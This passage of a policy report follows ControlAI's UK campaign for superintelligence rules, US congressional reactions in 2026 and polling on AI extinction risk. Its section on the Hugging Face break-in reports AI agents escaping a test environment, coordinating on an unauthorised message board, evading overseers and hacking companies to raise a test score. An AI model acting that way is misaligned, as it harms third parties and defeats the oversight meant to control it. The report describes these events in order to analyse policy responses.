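The third paragraph presents regulation as a matter of keeping a promise, so Labour MPs can sign it without opposing their party's policy, and Conservatives can sign it to accuse Labour of breaking its word. Signatories do not have to say what the regulation should contain. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who has led the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*) that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. But a colleague who wanted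 Britain to build less AI could sign the same text.

García Martínez reports that people initially told the group that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded. Lawmakers did sign, but the text commits them to less than its opening words suggest.

### How quickly the campaign grew

Of the 125 people who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and peers, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. About three ControlAI staff worked on the UK campaign and held over 160 meetings.

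García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. The evaluators give a later rate of about 48.5%. The two rates may not be comparable, because the later one leaves out lawmakers who already supported the cause when they met ControlAI. The group may also have become more persuasive, or signing may have felt safer once more colleagues had signed. Neither rate counts lawmakers who ignored the emails, and those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to persuasion.

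Briefings probably do not explain all the signatures. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different, undecided lawmakers, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. Many of the other 47 must have signed by email or before their meeting began. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which the evaluators credit with 5 to 10 signatures, or at most one per thousand emails. Some of the emails may also have helped the group get meetings.

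The evaluators called the campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British politics. They compared it with eight others:

- Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill
- the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union
- the Conservative Environment Network
- the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, a group of Conservative MPs opposed to net zero policies
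- a pledge for local councillors from the Palestine Solidarity Campaign
- Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote
- Results UK, a charity that has lobbied Parliament for 40 years
- the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran to demand a climate law.

They considered Zero Hour probably the closest match. Dividing the totals by the length of each campaign gives these rates for the four that are easiest to compare:

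| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, Westminster | 93 | 16 | 5.8 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, Westminster | 246 | about 66 | 3.7 |
| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, MPs only | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, MPs only | 412 | about 42 | 9.8 |

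ControlAI recruited lawmakers about twice as fast as Zero Hour overall, but its figure includes the devolved legislatures and Zero Hour's does not. Excluding those legislatures, ControlAI was about 1.6 times as fast. The two campaigns recruited MPs, the only lawmakers who can vote on a bill in the House of Commons, at the same rate.

ControlAI was not clearly more efficient than Zero Hour either. With three staff, it gained about 1.9 Westminster signatories per staff member per month. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, so its rate was between 1.9 and 3.7, although it also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs.

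Some differences favour ControlAI. Zero Hour's figure is an average over five and a half years, and campaigns usually win their easiest supporters first. ControlAI's recruitment seems to have slowed. It had passed 100 signatories by December 2025, after about a year, and added roughly 25 in the next five months. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, whereas very few lawmakers had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began its campaign.

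The campaigns asked lawmakers for different levels of commitment. The evaluators gave ControlAI and Zero Hour the same "high" rating for the commitment they demanded, but Zero Hour asks lawmakers to back a particular bill, while ControlAI's statement only asks the government to do what it promised. The Big Ask collected its 412 names on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that MPs can sign with almost no commitment.

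The evaluators compared ControlAI with well-known and relatively successful campaigns, which is a demanding test of its speed. But they left out campaigns that collected many signatures and then achieved nothing, so the comparison cannot show how often signatures lead to a law. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and some of its staff founded Torchbearer Community. The evaluators disclosed all this and invited criticism, but still concluded that donors should give ControlAI more money.

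An election can also quickly shrink a list of supporters. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but the 2024 election left it with 49. Scotland and Wales were due to elect new legislatures two days after the evaluators counted ControlAI's supporters.

### Two debates and an emergency switch

Signatories soon raised the subject in the House of Lords. Lord Fairfax secured a debate on 8 January 2026 and urged ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". He feared that they might have only about five years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In a second debate three weeks later, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a speaker who insisted they were "no Luddite" asked for safeguards and an international agreement. Another recalled that a British committee had proposed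 a 14-day limit on embryo research before scientists could keep embryos alive that long, and wanted similar foresight for AI. Peers did not have to make a decision in either debate.

Two more signatories, Lord Hunt and Baroness Berger, questioned ministers. In January, Baroness Lloyd told Lord Hunt that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Parallel Parliament. In February, Lord Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030, Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026) records. Both ministers pointed to the work of the government's AI Security Institute.

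Some of this interest came from outside ControlAI. MPs had already debated AI safety in December 2025 at the request of Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who does not appear on the group's published list of supporters.

Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties made the first attempt to change the law on 18 March 2026, when they proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the clause, which would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened essential services, national security or many lives. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and an operator could have appealed to the High Court.

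ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presented the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. This overstates what the clause would have done. It describes AI that can escape human oversight and compromise national security only in a list of topics for a six-monthly report, and the emergency powers did not depend on that description. Those powers would also have covered only data centres in the UK, and Berger told Ahmed that the country is completely reliant on American and Chinese models.

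MPs debated the clause on 16 June, along with dozens of other proposed changes. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, spoke at length in its favour, and another Labour MP endorsed the idea, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. But Sobel said he would not push it to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. A new clause enters a bill only if MPs agree to it, so NC12 went no further in the Commons that day.

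A vote on Sobel's clause would probably have gone badly. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted 255 to 77 against a Liberal Democrat clause requiring a strategy on foreign technology, even though it had supporters in several parties. Sobel would also have been asking Labour colleagues to vote against their own government. He kept their goodwill by withdrawing his clause, but nobody found out how many signatories would have voted for it.

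### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI's draft of the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the UK. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's statement, the bill defines superintelligence. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the definition would cover AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. A court could probably apply that test to an existing system, but by then a ban on building it would be too late. The drafters therefore added powers to monitor and restrict work leading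 to superintelligence. Those powers would determine how much ordinary AI research the law affected.

The emphasis had also changed since the first briefings. García Martínez opened those with extinction, but the bill defines the danger as damage to national security. In his speech, Sobel called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. An MP who finds talk of extinction embarrassing can comfortably discuss the danger in terms of defence.

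Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI's milder statement had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so a large group was willing to go further and back a ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

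Without government support, such a bill has very little chance. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech proposing a new law but provides no time to debate it later. MPs' own bills take priority on only 13 Fridays in the 2026–27 session, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026), and bills from MPs who win an annual ballot come first. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out, and supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote to end the debate. In May, about 46 MPs backed ControlAI's statement.

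If the day ends before MPs reach a bill, a single shout of "Object" stops it from going further. Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate* shows this happening to one bill after another, including those on animal shelters and pet microchips. Each time, the sponsor could only name another Friday for the bill. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November.

About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of the Big Ask campaign, and after 18 months the government adopted the idea of a climate law. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Sobel's bill could likewise matter if ministers borrow from it, even if it is never debated.

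### Whom ministers meet

Ministers are the people who can give a bill time and votes, and they hear mostly from the AI industry. The Torchbearer evaluators used official disclosures to count at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. The technology department accounted for 314 of them, about five a week. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in total and none at that department. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry voices combined had 28.

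These figures do not show what was discussed, and some meetings may have concerned investment or hospital software. Ministers also need to meet the companies to do their jobs. ControlAI's one meeting partly reflects its choice to concentrate on MPs and peers, and it has briefed the prime minister's office and presented a draft bill there. The counts are still good evidence of unequal access. Lawmakers outside government hear from industry too. Lord McNally, a signatory, told the Lords in June that briefings on AI seemed to come from two directions, and named the technology sector first, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

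The government's language changed during 2026. In December 2025 the technology department had insisted that existing regulators already covered AI. According to Westminster Brief, ministers were preparing a "regulation for growth" bill in July 2026, and Burnham, the new prime minister, had given his AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. On 7 September that minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that people's ability to control AI had to advance with its capabilities. The next day the government declined to support Sobel's bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later it still had not decided how far its rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

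ControlAI's campaign may have contributed to this change, but the summer's events are at least as good an explanation. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) attributes the government's actions to rapid technical progress and to several incidents in which AI agents did things their operators did not intend. Burnham also faced questions in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. He acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The report about Anthropic was awkward for the government because ministers had answered ControlAI's supporters by praising the institute.

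*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. They included the lack of legal powers to access models and of a "power to stop", which Sobel had tried to create with NC12. Of the committee's 11 members, only Chris Bloore is on ControlAI's published list. The committee drew attention to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. ControlAI could not have cited any of these incidents when it sent its first emails.

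## The insider warnings of 2026 and the response in Washington

ControlAI spent nearly two years warning British lawmakers about a danger that many of them could not picture. American lawmakers had a real incident to consider in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked into another company. A week after OpenAI admitted this, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. By early December, lawmakers had produced three major proposals but had not passed a law.

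### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on the test. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training.

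The evaluator METR investigated in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

More details emerged in early September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten other websites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

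The agents were pursuing a test score, which is very different from trying to kill people, so the attack is weak evidence about extinction. But they did ignore the limits of their task, cooperate with one another and evade their overseers, as safety researchers had long warned that models might. Lawmakers who found extinction too strange a subject could ask ordinary questions about the attack, such as when OpenAI had first noticed it.

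### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that they saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow all of them together. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

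The AI workers who signed the 2026 open letter wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter had asked companies to immediately stop training their most powerful systems, which most company leaders would not consider. A company could support the new request and carry on training. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter within about a day, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

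The signatories also differed from those of 2023. Most of the famous names on the pause letter were outside scientists and other public figures. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, but so did hundreds of academics. Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so as an employee of an AI company, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several of Anthropic's founders, among them its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Critics could hardly dismiss them as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

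Signing probably did most of them little harm, since their employers soon agreed with them. The letter is better evidence of what many people at the companies would say publicly than of any willingness to make sacrifices.

The organisers also published 76 personal comments, some much more alarmed than others. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more mildly that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase to explain its statement in 2023. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

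The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the letter, but the attack probably explains only part of the support. Collecting over a thousand names from rival companies in seven days would be very fast, so the organisers had probably started earlier. The letter is about the automation of AI research and does not mention the attack. The attack may still have persuaded hesitant employees to sign, and it gave journalists a reason to write about the letter. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

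### A resignation and the colleagues who agreed

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but kept going because they trusted themselves more than their rivals. Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete,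 though Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that he had not called it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Staff must stay for six months before they own any of the shares in their pay, so he gave up all of his, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes it hard to believe that he was advertising the company's products, as sceptics often suspect when AI companies discuss extinction.

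Axios called him a whistleblower, but he did not reveal any wrongdoing. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected it would be tempted to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believed, so they could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

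Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees were more worried. He added that researchers could only nudge AI towards better behaviour, and pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked real companies. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

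Hubinger's and Marks's statements are in some ways better evidence than the resignation, because both men led safety research at the company and knew what its methods could and could not do. Hubinger was describing his own field when he admitted that there was no plan, but his 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check. The figure was also not especially new. Nolan compared it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

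### Why so many people saw it

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, although more senior people had already given similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 after complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. Some journalists wrote that Coxon had reached 100 million people, but the same person can view a post several times.

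Lichtenberg suggested that anger about data centres had prepared the audience for the warnings. People who already disliked the industry might have been quicker to believe warnings about it. Opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov had found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict construction.

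He also considered a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A small accident, such as a few popular accounts sharing a post early, can start the process. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the huge audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

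Neither explanation takes much account of the Hugging Face attack, which became public between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Coxon's colleagues also confirmed his account within a day or so. Both the attack and the confirmation could have made his warning more believable than Sharma's, and comparing three posts can't separate these influences.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a 3,800-word essay calling for a slowdown. A *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) linked the two events. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing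 drastically faster since roughly the summer, but added that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown.

The resignation may explain when the essay was published better than it explains what the essay argued. In June, Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved far too slowly for AI, comparing governments to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. In July, he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

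Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Altman had said after the July attack that "we may have to pace" AI development, and he told staff in the week of Coxon's resignation that OpenAI was open to slowing down. But on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself, particularly if guided by the man whose company was winning.

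In November, Amodei (2026) called on Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to adopt mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is shorter than the six months in the 2023 pause letter, but a company would have to wait again after every big advance. The wait also targets the feedback loop at the centre of *AI 2027*. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

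David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an established company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The charge is plausible in one respect, because a rich company can afford outside testing and a 90-day delay more easily than a smaller rival can. But the delay would also hold back the leading companies, and their rivals could use it to catch up. How far the public believes warnings like Amodei's depends partly on the larger question of whether they help the companies that issue them.

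### What members of Congress proposed

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Their proposals varied widely.

Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee to study AI across subjects now split among existing committees. Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because the panel might intrude on their committees' work, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support.

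Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran were also promoting a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system. The bill was already bipartisan when Coxon resigned. Moran supported both a kill switch and the advance of AI, calling for "prudent policymaking" because "we need AI to flourish". A switch would have helped at Hugging Face only if OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing. In a letter of 31 July, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), members complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack as it happened.

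Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". On television, he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, calling a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. None were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Officials had responded coolly to Tegmark's pause letter in 2023, but he was now invited to brief senators alongside Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

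Sanders also used the insiders' warnings to support his own bill, writing that those developing AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" (quoted in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). On 23 September he and other lawmakers presented legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, by contrast, set conditions for lifting a ban.

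### Those who were not persuaded

President Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. He worried that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the race, and said it was well ahead of China. Vice President Vance had given a similar answer in 2025 when asked about a pause. Trump's government had also pressed the other G20 countries that September to leave AI largely unregulated, Tuoi Tre News reported, although *Pacing the Frontier* had asked it to support international work on slowing AI. Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as another panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

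Republican leaders in Congress showed little urgency. The House had only four meeting days left before the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting broader AI rules.

Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The most senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. But the same lawmaker supported a select committee, because its members could learn about AI and spare other committees' staff the work. Lawmakers can therefore support a proposal without believing in the danger. This case also suggests that a frightening prediction can put off a lawmaker who would have listened to a narrower argument.

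### Three proposals by December

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

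The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what the insiders wanted, since it would give the government a way to slow the leading companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, such as the harm OpenAI's agents caused at Hugging Face. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Coxon had warned of a catastrophe by the end of the decade, so even if Congress passed the draft at once, much of the remaining time would be gone before most of them took effect.

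None of the three bills had become law. Any still pending when the new Congress begins in January would lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### What moved Congress?

The letters that members sent are the best evidence, because they carry dates and usually explain what prompted them.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat) | Asked OpenAI for a briefing | The attack, and why OpenAI did not stop it |
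| 10 August | Greg Casar (Democrat) | Asked OpenAI to publish its logs | The attack |
| 2 September | Casar | Told OpenAI its answer was "insufficient" | Missing logs and poor security |
| 8 September | Josh Hawley (Republican) | Opened an investigation | The attack and "existential risk" |
| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Demanded records from OpenAI | New evidence about the attack |
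| 9 September | Luna | Called for a special session | AI and the country's future |
| 23 September | Sanders and others | Presented a bill | A ban on superintelligence |

The attack on Hugging Face prompted some members of Congress to act before Coxon spoke. Ogles and Ramirez made a bipartisan request for a briefing ten days after OpenAI's disclosure (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). In August, Representative Casar sent questions about the timeline and OpenAI's security (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). He followed up six days before Coxon resigned, and later joined Sanders in planning the ban on superintelligence. Senator Blumenthal's letter, published the day after the resignation, opens with new evidence about OpenAI's agents (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). His office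 credits reporting by the *New York Times* in its press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026).

The insiders' warnings seem to have drawn in more members of Congress and widened the discussion. In July and August, members mainly asked how one company had lost control of a test, but in September some were discussing whether AI could end humanity. Hawley told Altman that he would examine the attack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", CyberScoop reported. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). His subcommittee heard testimony from Daniel Kokotajlo on 30 September.

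Even Hawley's inquiry is hard to attribute to one cause. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* presents it as a response to the alarm that Coxon started. But CyberScoop dates Hawley's letter to Tuesday, apparently the day of Coxon's post, and he would probably have needed longer than that to prepare 16 questions. New details of the attack also came out that week. Members heard about the attack and the warnings at the same time, and Marks had cited the hacking to support his own warning, so the attack probably made the warnings more persuasive.

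Some members of Congress had proposals ready because they were already working on AI legislation. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had negotiated for months over the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill on frontier AI safety that would also override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill, according to a commentary by LawAI. On the morning of 10 September, less than two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. They must have begun work on it before Coxon resigned.

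These drafts show that there was earlier interest, but not who created it. Campaigners had been warning politicians for years, and the companies had their own requests. In the week of the resignation, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. American lobbying disclosures list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not what they asked for, so the influence of private lobbying is much harder to trace than the influence of a public letter.

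The election had a clearer effect on the timetable than on anyone's beliefs. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won, and one, Joe Morelle, attacked Republicans for having done "absolutely nothing". In April, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a leading issue for voters. By the autumn, candidates in both parties were campaigning on AI, but they focused mainly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026).

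Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, which gives politicians less reason to fear the industry's money. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature, and he had dismissed the danger of extinction two days after Coxon's warning.

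## What polls show about belief and priority

Polls available by September 2026 gave very different numbers for how Americans saw the danger from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Almost four months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

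Two more polls came out that September. In a Politico poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), almost two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which need not mean extinction. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans the same question several times, from a few days after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023) to September 2026 (YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

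| Date | Pollster | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | How concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 adults | How large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
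| September 2026 | YouGov | US adults | Same question as in April 2023 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | US adults | Whether they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people | Most did |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | How concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

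### Why the figures range from 27% to 73%

People can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Suppose a voter puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 3%. She could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because a 3% chance of everyone dying frightens her, and tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. If Politico asked her how large the risk was, she could defend almost any answer, because there is no agreed definition of a "moderate" risk of extinction.

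Quinnipiac's question was also about a milder event than the one YouGov asks about, which is AI ending the human race. AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, in Quinnipiac's wording, without anyone dying.

In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, 26% called it moderate, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. A journalist could therefore report 17%, 37% or 63% in a headline, depending on which answers were counted. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used the 63% figure, although Politico had asked people how big the risk was, not how frightened they were.

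Two YouGov polls taken six weeks apart in 2025 differ even more. In late June, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of 1,112 adult citizens were concerned about AI ending the human race. In mid-August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 16% chose AI. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. The gap probably doesn't mean that concern collapsed, because only the August question made people compare AI with other dangers.

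Telling a pollster that one is somewhat concerned takes no effort. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. When respondents could pick only three in August 2025, just 2% picked aliens. People clearly worry more about AI than about aliens, but some of the recorded concern about AI is probably just as shallow.

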